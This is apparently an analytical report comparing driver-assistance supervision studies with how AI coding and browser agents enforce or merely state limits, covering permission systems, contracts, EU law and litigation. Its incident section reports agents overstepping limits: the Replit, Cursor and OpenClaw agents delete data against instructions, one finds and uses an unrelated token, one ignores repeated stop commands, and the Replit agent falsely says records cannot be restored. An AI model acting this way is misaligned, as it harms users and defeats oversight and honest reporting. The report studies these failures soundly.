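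The study can't show whether Group C's training caused its behaviour. A researcher stressed the system's benefits in that training and demonstrated it first, so a causal link would support the worry that marketing undermines the manual's warnings. But Group C also had different software, came from a slightly different recruitment pool and drove more than twice as much as either other group.

Trust also depends on more than how rarely a system goes wrong. In the owner survey, 23% of ProPILOT Assist users and 25% of Super Cruise users said their car had done something unexpected that forced them to intervene, yet Super Cruise users were more than four times as likely to feel comfortable not watching. Mueller and colleagues suggest that steering design contributes. ProPILOT Assist stays on while the driver steers within the lane, which keeps the driver involved, whereas Autopilot's steering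 switches off if the driver turns the wheel hard enough.

### Looking at a hazard and still hitting it

An experiment by Volvo engineers casts doubt on Tesla's argument that an attentive driver is enough to make Autopilot safe on ordinary highways. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) asked 106 drivers to supervise cars with highly reliable automation on a test track. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag.

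Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The researchers had also told them about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it. Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to the drivers' expectations. The drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act.

This is strong evidence that neither instructions nor gaze monitoring is enough, but 28% is a poor estimate of what would happen on a public road. The figure combines results for the car and the bag, and a driver might reasonably decide not to swerve for a bag. People on a test track may also assume that the researchers will keep them safe.

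Simulator results are consistent with this. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers began their first evasive manoeuvre significantly later with hands-off automation than when driving manually, and had less time left before a collision. Most acted in anticipation of the hazard when driving manually.

Neither experiment tested a limit on road type, but the results suggest that enforcing one would also protect drivers who fail to act even though they are watching the road.

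### What alerts and lockouts change

Alerts change drivers' behaviour, and the best evidence comes from Teslas. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Model 3 for a month. Each first got half an hour of instruction and an hour of training on the road. As in earlier Teslas, the alerts depended on steering-wheel torque. They escalated from a silent message on the central screen to a lockout from Autosteer for the rest of the trip.

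The drivers covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 alert sequences, on average one every 3.2 miles. They ended 98% of these at the silent first stage. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first-stage alerts rose 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of escalated alerts fell 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5.

Tesla told the drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times, but the software allowed lapses as long as they responded to the first message. Over the month, the drivers learned the alert schedule, and their behaviour moved towards what the software allowed. They had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of alerts in the first week, but only 43% by the fourth week. They also took their hands off again about a second sooner after an alert ended. Around first-stage alerts, they spent more time looking away from both the road and the car's display,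 and more time on tasks unrelated to driving.

About half of the first-stage alerts came when the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to register. The alerts also drew drivers' eyes away from the road because they appeared on the central screen. Drivers watched the road 77% of the time just before an alert but only 56% of the time during it.

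Lockouts became rarer too, falling from nine in the first week to four, two and then one. Mueller and colleagues call them effective deterrents, but the data are too weak to support that. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the decline mostly reflects one person's behavior, and the study had no comparison group without lockouts. McGee's many strikeouts did not deter him, but he could clear them within seconds, whereas the lockouts in the study lasted for the rest of the trip. The one-week suspensions in Tesla's 2023 recall are much harsher than either.

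Still, only four of the 14 drivers were ever locked out, and they were the ones who most needed it. Escalating prompts seem to be enough to prevent very long lapses for most people, but a few need to lose access.

Drivers' own reports in the owner survey show a similar pattern. Among owners who had received an alert while doing something else, 36% of Autopilot users and 34% of ProPILOT Assist users said they now did such things less often. Only 7% of Super Cruise users said the same, while 10% said they did them more often. A few owners cheated, for example by strapping a water bottle to the steering wheel to fool the sensor. Among those whose system had locked them out, 62% of Autopilot users and 70% of Super Cruise users said they knew why, and a lockout can't teach much to drivers who don't know the reason for it.

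The Volvo trial is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of stronger alerts. In the last two weeks, Group A drove hands-free for 6.2% of its time with Pilot Assist, in stretches that averaged 11.1 seconds. Group C, which had the stronger hands-on alerts, did so for 2.0% of the time, in stretches that averaged 3.8 seconds. Volvo's representatives thought the shorter stretches were consistent with the design. But Group C was also the most distracted, and Group B, which had the older alerts, hardly ever took both hands off the wheel. If the new alerts had an effect, they probably changed what drivers did with their hands, which the alerts monitored, and not where they looked. Reagan said in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that the team could not say for sure that the differences between the groups were related to the software.

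Mueller and colleagues suggest that earlier alerts would leave drivers less time to exploit, but they say this needs testing. NHTSA's comparison of two-second and seven-second prompts supports their suggestion.

### Where the studies disagree

NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, the largest field study, found no such problem. Researchers lent ten vehicles to 120 drivers for four weeks each and recorded 70,384 miles with both steering and speed control active, nearly six times the Autopilot mileage in the Tesla study. Drivers did other things at the wheel, but this was unrelated to whether the automation was on, and they responded well to requests to intervene.

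Part of the conflict may come from averaging. Over all four weeks of the Volvo trial, Group A was distracted for about 11% of its time with Pilot Assist and 14% of its time without it, and Group B for 11% and 12%. The rise in the second half doesn't show in these averages because most of the Pilot Assist driving happened in the first half. If NHTSA's researchers also compared whole months, they could have missed a similar change. Averaging wouldn't explain Group C, which was distracted about twice as much with Pilot Assist as without it throughout the trial.

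Reagan and colleagues cite work by McDonnell and others, who retested drivers after six weeks with a Level 2 car and found a higher workload with the automation on than with it off. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that experienced users relax. The drivers may have been making an effort to supervise the automation, or the routes may have been unfamiliar or demanding enough to keep them alert.

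These methods measure different things. Researchers can use surveys to ask people who have owned a car for years what they believe, but people misremember their habits or make them sound better than they are. Naturalistic studies record what drivers do, but usually with a few volunteers in borrowed cars who know the cameras are there. These studies also seldom show what happens when the automation fails, because real emergencies are rare. On test tracks and in simulators, researchers can stage that failure for every driver without the real danger. A survey could hardly have produced Victor's finding about expectation, because the drivers would presumably have said that they knew they had to brake.

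None of these methods counts crashes, but the NTSB's 2026 report cites an IIHS study that did. It compared Nissans and BMWs that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features. After adjusting for factors such as headlights and visibility, IIHS found that the Level 2 systems did not lower crash rates. This doesn't support the idea that the extra assistance more than makes up for drivers paying less attention. But the cars were 2013–2019 models, and an overall crash rate can't show whether the systems helped on freeways and did harm on roads where their makers had advised against using them.

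## Surveys of what AI agents' documents state and their software enforces

Developers of AI agents use software to limit what an agent can access, such as the folders it can write to. Limits on what people may use an agent for, such as a ban on unreviewed high-stakes decisions, mostly exist only in writing. Researchers who surveyed products, source code and contracts in 2026 also found that users can switch off much of the software enforcement.

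### What products restrict, and how

Wang and colleagues reviewed 59 academic papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plug-ins as they stood in April 2026. They counted how many offered each of five ways for a human to influence an agent's security.

| Mechanism | Products (of 21) | Papers (of 59) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope configuration (which folders, tools or networks the agent can use) | 16 | 4 |
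| Runtime approval (permission prompts) | 15 | 5 |
| Policy specification (rules in plain language, configuration or code) | 14 | 13 |
| Trust labels on data and tools | 0 | 8 |
| Intent anchoring (checking actions against the user's request) | 0 | 5 |

These counts show only that a product offers a mechanism, which may be off by default. The team relied on public material such as documentation and engineering blogs, so the counts also depend on vendors describing their products accurately.

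The 16 products with scope configuration restrict six kinds of thing: tools and commands, files and folders, network access, the environment the agent runs in, code repositories or cloud resources, and credentials. Of the 14 products with written policies, nine set rules for a whole tool or resource, and only three set rules for individual actions or for the values inside a command.

Products also enforce their restrictions at different layers. A check inside the agent's application is the easiest to defeat, because a bug or a prompt injection (text planted in a file or web page that the model takes as an instruction) can get past it. An attacker has to break a separate system to defeat an operating-system sandbox, a virtual machine or a cloud platform's access controls. A typical product combines two or three layers.

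Of the 14 product policies that Wang and colleagues classified, 5 rely on the model to comply, including the rules files of Claude Code and Cursor and the planning instructions of Devin, while none of the 13 academic proposals do. How strongly a rule is enforced depends largely on who writes it. End users mostly write rules in plain language, while developers and administrators write configuration that ordinary software checks, so an end user who wants an enforced limit has to learn something close to programming.

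The zero for intent anchoring may already be out of date. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer called Guardian in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a command would need the user's approval, a separate model session judges it against a written policy, and the command fails if the reviewer times out. Anthropic's Claude Code has a comparable step. Guardian checks commands against a policy and not strictly against the user's request, so whether it counts as intent anchoring depends on the definition. Either way, models in two leading coding agents now do some of the judging that Wang and colleagues found only humans doing.

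### Defaults, and the modes that remove them

Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven coding agents in their July 2026 versions, which is better evidence of what software does than its documentation. They found very different starting points:

- Codex has an operating-system sandbox for Linux, macOS and Windows. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), the sandbox is on by default and blocks network access.
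- Claude Code has an optional sandbox. By default it can only read, and asks the user before it writes anything.
- OpenCode, an open-source agent, allows almost everything inside the project folder. It asks before touching other folders, reading files that usually hold passwords, or continuing when it seems stuck in a loop.
- Hermes, also open source, has no sandbox of its own but refuses a dozen catastrophic commands, such as formatting a disk. It refuses them even in the mode that skips approvals.
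- Pi, a third open-source agent, runs commands with all of the user's permissions. Its developers argue that a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary".

Codex's network block is one of the clearest examples of an enforced limit in AI agents, because any attempt to send a file to an outside server fails. Hermes and OpenCode are among the larger programs in the group, so their lack of a sandbox looks deliberate rather than the result of limited engineering effort.

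Wang and colleagues also sort products by their default permissions, from open (everything allowed until the user restricts it) to closed (everything denied until the user permits it). The labels are a little imprecise. They list Cursor's Auto-Run and the "YOLO" mode of GitHub's Copilot CLI as default-open, although a user has to switch both on. They also list Copilot CLI as default-closed, because it requires the user to trust each folder first.

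*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports that in the tested products that have a mode for skipping prompts, the most permissive setting also drops the sandbox. A single click then gives any injected instruction the user's full access to the computer. A product could instead skip the prompts and keep the sandbox.

The effect of clicking "always allow" also builds up over a session. Let $E_t$ be the set of actions an agent can take without asking after the user has answered $t$ prompts. In most of the products that Wang and colleagues studied, an answer can add to this set but nothing in the session takes away from it, so

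$$E_0 \subseteq E_1 \subseteq E_2 \subseteq \dots$$

If the declared domain $D$ stays the same, the gap $E_t \setminus D$ can only stay the same or grow. Only two of the surveyed products, OpenClaw and Cursor (through its administrator policy), supported any narrowing. None of the products showed users how far their permissions had grown during a session.

### What developers disclose

For many agents, outsiders can't tell what the software enforces. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025, with 45 fields for each. Eight of the fields concern safety, and the team found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%).

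| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat, including some coding agents | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |

Nine of the 30 agents had a documented sandbox or virtual machine, and nine had no documented guardrails at all. Seven of the 13 enterprise agents had guardrails that the customer could set up, but no documented containment. Five agents offered a "watch mode", in which the user oversees critical actions as they happen. Some browser agents asked for approval only at risky steps such as logging in and paying.

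A safeguard may exist even if the Index has no entry for it. Staufer and colleagues gave developers four weeks to correct the record, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Researchers can also easily overlook a document. In another survey, *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) claimed eight times that vendors' documentation lacked something, and later checks of the same collection refuted five of those claims. The Index probably overstates some gaps too, even though a second annotator reviewed every entry.

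The opposite error is also possible, because a documented safeguard may not work. Developers had published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and there was no public information on outside testing for 23.

### Particular products compared

Farrag and Saber compared the documentation of four coding agents with the contracts that govern them. The table combines some of their findings with material from Staufer and colleagues, Barbaste and colleagues, and OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies*. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and merging it means accepting the change.

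| Agent | Stated limit or duty | Where it is written | Does software stop a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (coding) | Review changes before merging | Documentation | Only in "auto mode", which blocks unapproved merges and production deployments until a person retries them |
| Cursor (coding) | The user must evaluate every suggestion | Terms of service | No; an optional feature can approve low-risk changes itself |
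| GitHub Copilot cloud agent (coding) | A human must review and merge the agent's pull requests | Documentation | Partly; the agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request, but nothing checks that the human reads it |
| ChatGPT Agent (browser use) | No automated decisions in sensitive domains without human involvement | Policy page | Only where the decision involves a step that needs approval, such as a checkout |
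| HubSpot Breeze (enterprise) | A person approves the agent's actions | Agent settings | Yes by default, but the customer can change this, and automatically triggered agents can run unattended |
| Pi (open source) | Users who want isolation must add it | Security documentation | No; Pi only checks that the user trusts a project before loading its extensions |

Clause 1.4 of Cursor's terms makes the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion, but Cursor also sells a feature that evaluates pull requests and approves those below a risk threshold the user has set. The clause and the feature may not conflict legally, since people can delegate a task and stay responsible for it. But an approval looks the same in the record whether a person or the software made the judgement, so nobody can use the record to check whether the user evaluated anything.

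GitHub is stricter. The person who assigned a task to the agent can't approve the resulting pull request either, and automated workflows don't run on it by default until someone with write access clicks a button. Even so, that person can click without reading the changes carefully. A separate GitHub feature lets a user tell a Copilot session to merge a pull request as soon as the platform's rules allow.

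In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic warns that in this mode a boundary the user has stated can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation to save space. A driver may forget a limit stated in a car's manual, but the manual still contains it.

Farrag and Saber list 18 such mechanisms, 15 of which pause the work until a check happens. Users or administrators can turn on, turn off or sometimes bypass 13 of the 15. The two exceptions are GitHub's block on the agent merging its own pull requests and Devin's mandatory approval for every deployment through its hosting feature.

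Browser agents differ in the same way. Staufer and colleagues report that ChatGPT Agent stops for approval at sensitive steps, while Perplexity's Comet proceeds on its own once the user gives it a task. Browser agents can evidently be built to pause before a payment.

### What a limit in the terms of use does

A limit in a contract mainly allocates responsibility between the provider and the customer and lets the provider act against an account after a breach. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, read 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools. The providers generally gave users the rights to the output and made them responsible for its correctness and consequences, however much of the work the agent had done on its own.

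Some contracts go further and shift losses to the customer. Anthropic caps its liability to consumers at $100 or the amount they paid, whichever is greater. Replit requires users to cover losses it incurs from their use of the platform. OpenAI promises to protect some enterprise customers against legal claims over output, unless they "disabled, ignored, or did not use" its safety features. This exception could change behaviour before anything goes wrong, because it gives customers a financial reason to leave those features on.

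Anthropic's *Usage Policy* provides for warnings, slower service, suspension and termination in response to breaches. Anthropic also runs real-time safeguards that may block some outputs. Account action can deter customers and prevent repeat offences, but it usually comes after the harm and depends on the provider noticing the breach. A breach is hard to notice when it consists of skipping a required step. For example, Anthropic requires a qualified person to review advice or decisions in areas such as medicine, credit and law before anyone relies on them, but this review typically happens outside Anthropic's systems.

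In November 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* similarly prohibited automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, such as housing and employment, without human review.

Written limits can also change while the software stays the same. Anthropic's 2025 *Usage Policy Update* confined the company's high-risk requirements to consumer-facing output and excluded dealings between businesses. By November 2026, the requirements applied to anyone who used Anthropic's products to make a type of recommendation listed in the policy. This change may have extended them to a lender that used the model only internally to assess loan applications.

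The same policy has a requirement much like what the NTSB asked of carmakers. If a customer uses Anthropic's models to control equipment that could hurt someone, the equipment or a controller "independent of model output" must enforce limits on things like speed, force and operating area. A person must also be able to stop the equipment at any time. Anthropic evidently doesn't consider a prompt sufficient to enforce these limits. But the requirement is itself a declared limit, since a customer could ignore it and connect the model directly to the equipment.

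Users may not know what duties they have agreed to. Treude found that product interfaces rarely display these duties, so developers may see them only when they create an account. In the documentation they collected, Farrag and Saber found no mechanism for recording whether a user had carried out the required check. For example, GitHub's audit log records that someone submitted a review but not whether the reviewer approved the change.

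GitHub requires individual users to review, test and validate output, but its main documents for volume customers contain no such express duty. Farrag and Saber note that other law may still impose one.

### Foreseeable misuse under EU law

A contract doesn't settle what a developer owes under product law, just as Tesla's manual didn't settle its liability for the Key Largo crash. The EU has two relevant laws, the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive.

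The AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of such misuse and reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. Providers must then add controls for the risks that remain, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A provider that could feasibly block a dangerous use would therefore struggle to justify only warning against it in the instructions.

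These duties apply only to high-risk systems, a category that covers uses such as screening job applicants. Farrag and Saber point out that the Act's classification does not put coding agents in this category. For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to competent people with the authority to exercise it.

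The Act also gives written limits legal force, so a developer worried about regulation has a good reason to write them down even if no software enforces them. A system's intended purpose depends partly on the provider's instructions and marketing, so a provider can help keep a general-purpose agent out of the high-risk category by excluding high-risk uses in writing. Under Article 25, a customer who puts the agent to such a use anyway takes on the provider's duties. The original provider would normally have to help the customer meet those duties, but is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn the system into a high-risk one.

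The Product Liability Directive is stricter. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Courts take reasonably foreseeable use into account when deciding whether a product is defective. A company can't use a contract to exclude this liability towards an injured person, so "at your own risk" would be no defence. A warning also doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe.

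But only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. A business whose agent deletes its production database would have to rely mainly on its contract, which may cap liability. The Directive also exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity, which may protect some of the projects with the fewest built-in restrictions.

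### Amazon's terms and Perplexity's agent

The most important recent ruling on agents and written limits concerned a limit set by a website. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to have the agent identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025. It alleged that the agent had entered customers' password-protected accounts in breach of Amazon's terms of service, and that this violated federal and Californian anti-hacking laws, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

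In March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. The court found that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if the customer had given theirs. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) questions whether terms of service should override a customer's decision to let an agent use their account.

On 4 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to address how the anti-hacking law applies to agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The court reasoned that the user, with the help of Perplexity's tool, is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, as Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*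 summarises it. (The institute had filed a brief against Amazon's position.)

The decision makes it harder for a website to turn a breach of its terms into a hacking claim against an agent's developer, but the terms may still have force. Amazon's claims rested on anti-hacking law, so the court did not decide whether a customer who sends an agent breaks a contract with Amazon. The panel also limited its ruling to the facts before it and left open liability in other legal contexts, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*. The agent in this case depended on the user's direction, so a court might rule differently on one that shopped for weeks on a standing instruction.

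Amazon could have enforced its own limit if it had been able to recognise the agent, but few agents are easy to identify. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of 30 agents published stable identifiers that websites could check, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a site verify where they come from.

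### The case for leaving a limit in writing

Developers have a reasonable case for not enforcing every limit they state. A general-purpose agent uses the same clicks and keystrokes for permitted and prohibited purposes. If it sorts a spreadsheet of names by score, it may be ranking quiz entrants or choosing which employees to dismiss, and the file may not show which. The software may also be unable to detect whether a qualified person will read the result. A block broad enough to catch every prohibited case would also stop much harmless work.

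Customers' needs differ too. Anthropic's policy doesn't rule out whole industries, and it lets the company tailor restrictions for some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. Security researchers have legitimate reasons to do things that would be alarming in other settings. Even so, a company can sometimes accommodate these differences and still enforce a limit. Anthropic blocks some cybersecurity and life-science work in real time by default, but customers can apply for adjusted safeguards, and those who are verified can get an exception.

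Enforcement also costs money. Barbaste and colleagues found that a built-in sandbox takes many thousands of lines of code. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a standard file in which websites would list what agents may do. It deliberately leaves out enforcement because many small sites could not afford it and enforcement techniques will change faster than the permissions. A common format would still give sites that add enforcement later a clear rule to apply. Pi's developers also worry that a sandbox can create false confidence, which is a fair objection to a leaky sandbox but not to one that works.

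These arguments are strongest for limits on what an agent is used for, such as a ban on unreviewed employment decisions. They are much weaker for limits on events that software can recognise, such as a payment, a merge, a production deployment or a connection to the internet. For each of these events, at least one product already stops or pauses. A developer that states such a limit without enforcing it in software therefore can't argue that breaches are hard to detect. The only argument left is that customers should decide for themselves, which is close to Tesla's position that the driver chooses the road.

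## Incident reports of AI agents acting outside written limits

In four incidents between July 2025 and April 2026, AI agents took destructive actions that a written rule or a normal approval process should have prevented. Each incident has a first-hand report from the user, a statement from a company involved, or both. The accounts and credentials the agents were using already allowed these actions, so no agent had to get past a technical barrier.

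### Replit and the code freeze

Replit is a platform where people build apps by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was using it to build an app and had declared a "code and action freeze", a ban on changes to live systems. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the project's rules file, replit.md, prohibited changes without explicit permission and required the agent to show every proposed change first. Lemkin also repeated the freeze in conversation, warning the agent eleven times in capital letters, by SaaStr's count.

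The agent nevertheless had direct access to the live data. Replit used a single database for previews, testing and production (the version of an app that real users rely on). SaaStr says it had not realised this. When the database appeared to be empty, the agent ran a command that changed it and wiped the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It then falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the records, but he recovered them himself.

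The lasting harm was modest. Fortune (2025) describes a live company database, but heise online reports that Lemkin said the data was real and the app was only a demo. He put his loss at about 100 hours of work.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion "should never be possible" and promised to separate development databases from production ones. Replit had no way to do this before, according to Runtime's *The dark side of the AI coding boom*, and it launched a beta version of the feature within days.

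That change turned a declared limit into an enforced one for most apps. Replit now says in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database and can only read a copy of it. On its current infrastructure, Replit automatically creates the separate production database when a user publishes an app whose development database contains data. Users with an older type of development database must turn on the separation in the publishing settings.

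The agent can still cause data loss indirectly. It can restructure the development database, and publishing the app applies those changes to production. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so the last safeguard against this kind of loss is a permission prompt. The block also covers only the database that Replit manages, and an app can use an outside one instead.

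Replit permanently blocked the most damaging kind of change, but it did not enforce the temporary freeze on all changes that Lemkin had declared. Masad also promised a planning-only mode, in which users can talk to the agent without risking their code, though SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze.

### PocketOS and the misplaced token

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, founder Jer Crane describes how Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database on 24 April 2026.

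Crane says the written limits were in Cursor's system prompt and in PocketOS's own project rules. The rule the agent quoted afterwards prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, but the agent did its damage through a cloud provider's interface, so it violated the rule's purpose but arguably not its wording.

The agent was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the software. It ran into a problem with a credential, searched for another one, and found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token gave full control of the company's account with Railway, the cloud provider that stored its data.

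The agent used it to delete a storage volume, apparently assuming this would affect only the staging environment. The volume held the production database, and the backups disappeared from view along with it. The deletion took one request and nine seconds, and Railway's software did not ask for confirmation.

The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began to rebuild the rest from payment histories, calendars and emails. By 27 April, Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Accounts written before then, including Crane's, overstate the permanent loss.

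In Railway's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms Crane's account of the request and the token but disputes his account of the choices PocketOS had. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all. Abdelwahab says customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make this obvious.

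Both are partly right. Railway's ordinary tokens could be restricted to a particular environment but, as Abdelwahab describes them, not to particular types of action. A token meant for managing domains and restricted to PocketOS's production environment might still have been able to delete the production volume.

Railway has since made deletions through this interface reversible for 48 hours, as they already were on its dashboard, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. An agent with the same token could still delete the volume. In the formula for expected harm, Railway's change lowers $h_G$, the harm done outside the declared domain, without changing $g$, the share of activity there. The remedy is sensible because customers often have good reason to delete volumes. Tom's Hardware had seen no response from Cursor or Anthropic.

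Crane's own conclusion was that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing", which is essentially the NTSB's distinction between soft and hard constraints.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to go through her email. She wrote the limit into her request, telling the agent to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to" (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026). OpenClaw was running on her Mac mini and could run commands to search and delete her mail, and nothing outside the model required her approval.

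The agent began deleting every email older than a certain date that was not on a list of messages to keep. Yue repeatedly told it to stop in messages from her phone, but it carried on until she ran to the computer. It removed hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). Its commands referred to trashing the emails, so she may have been able to restore them.

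Yue said her instruction was lost in compaction, the condensing of long conversations that can also erase a user's stated boundaries in Claude Code. Her real inbox was much larger than the "toy" inbox on which she had tested the agent. The OpenClaw Playbook, an unofficial guide, says compaction is on by default and changes only the text the model receives next. The full conversation stays on disk, so if Yue is right, the instruction was still on her computer when the agent violated it.

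Yue's explanation is plausible, but a lost instruction could explain only why the deletions started, not why the agent ignored new messages telling it to stop. Alternatively, standing instructions to "be proactive" may have overridden her request. Yue said she had deleted all such instructions she could find but might have missed some, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* points out that there are no public session logs and no analysis from OpenClaw's developers.

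Yue had reason to trust the agent after successful trials on the toy inbox, just as drivers have reason to trust a car after uneventful miles. But those trials couldn't reveal a fault that appears only in a session long enough to need condensing.

The known fixes also relied on written instructions. According to 3DTested, the agent afterwards edited its own memory file, whose contents survive compaction. A release in March made instructions about persona and language survive too, and OpenClaw Hub's *OpenClaw v2026.3.13* describes an assistant that stays sarcastic after several summaries. Neither change adds a check between the model and the mailbox. A credential that let the agent read mail but not delete it would have enforced Yue's limit, though she would then have had to delete the messages herself.

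### Amazon's Kiro outage

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, went down after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to it. This is the most disputed of the four cases. Most of the detail comes from four people who spoke anonymously to the Financial Times.

Kiro normally needs approval from two people before it can push changes, according to *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (Hart, 2026). It is not publicly known whether this limit was a written rule or a software check. The limit did not stop Kiro, which had its operator's permissions. A human error had made those permissions broader than expected.

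According to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's report, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon says the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. It also says no customers enquired about the disruption. Amazon then added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

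Amazon attributes the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual change, and it called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The newspaper's sources also described a second outage involving another Amazon coding tool. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false, and the public evidence doesn't show which account is right.

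The outage depended on the misconfigured role, as Amazon says, because Kiro could not have deleted the environment with narrower permissions. But the permissions don't explain why they were used to delete it. An engineer with the same permissions might have looked for a less drastic repair. Amazon's statement doesn't address the report that Kiro chose the deletion.

The two explanations are compatible, and an independent investigator could have listed both, as the NTSB listed several causes for the Williston crash. Amazon's position resembles Tesla's argument that the driver is responsible for choosing the road. A company that builds agents can foresee that people will give them too much access by mistake, so it has to plan for that.

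### Three ways a written limit fails

These cases are often lumped together as agents "going rogue", but a written limit can fail in different ways that need different remedies.

| What happened to the limit | Nearest incident | Vehicle counterpart | Would a better written instruction help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user took the agent outside its stated use | Amazon, in part | A driver switching on Autosteer on a highway with crossing traffic | Only if the user did not know the limit |
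| The model disregarded an instruction it had received | PocketOS, and probably Replit | None; Autopilot's software never used the manual | Sometimes, but not dependably |
| The instruction had dropped out of the model's context | Yue's inbox, by her account | A driver who has forgotten the manual | Yes, if it stays in the context |

Only the first row, the Amazon case, closely matches the Autopilot pattern, and even that match is imperfect. A Tesla driver can see that a road has driveways, but Kiro's operator apparently didn't know how broad the permissions were. There is also no sign that Amazon had ruled out using Kiro for this kind of work. Lemkin, Crane and Yue were using their agents for the kind of ordinary tasks the products are meant for.

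People may take agents outside their stated use more often than incident reports show. A deleted database is obvious within minutes, and its owner has good reason to complain. But if an employer lets an agent reject job applicants without the human review that the provider's terms require, the applicants probably won't find out, and the employer has no reason to publicise it. Incident reports would miss most breaches of this kind even if they were common.

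It can also be hard to tell whether a model disregarded an instruction or no longer had it in its context. The Replit agent later cited the directive in replit.md, but it could have reread the file when Lemkin questioned it. He had been working with the agent for over 100 hours, long enough for early instructions to drop out of its context. His repeated warnings make that less likely but don't rule it out. The exact text the model received just before the deletion would show whether the instruction was still there.

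Software can reinsert a lost rule after every summary, but this doesn't help when the model has the rule in its context and breaks it anyway. An access restriction works in both cases. Replit's agent can no longer write to the production database, whatever its context contains.

### The agents' explanations of themselves

Much of the press coverage relied on what the agents wrote afterwards. The Replit agent wrote that it had "panicked", and the Cursor agent wrote that it had violated every principle it was given. These statements are weak evidence of why an agent acted. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and that they can be sycophantic. An agent may well write a confession because an angry user asked for one.

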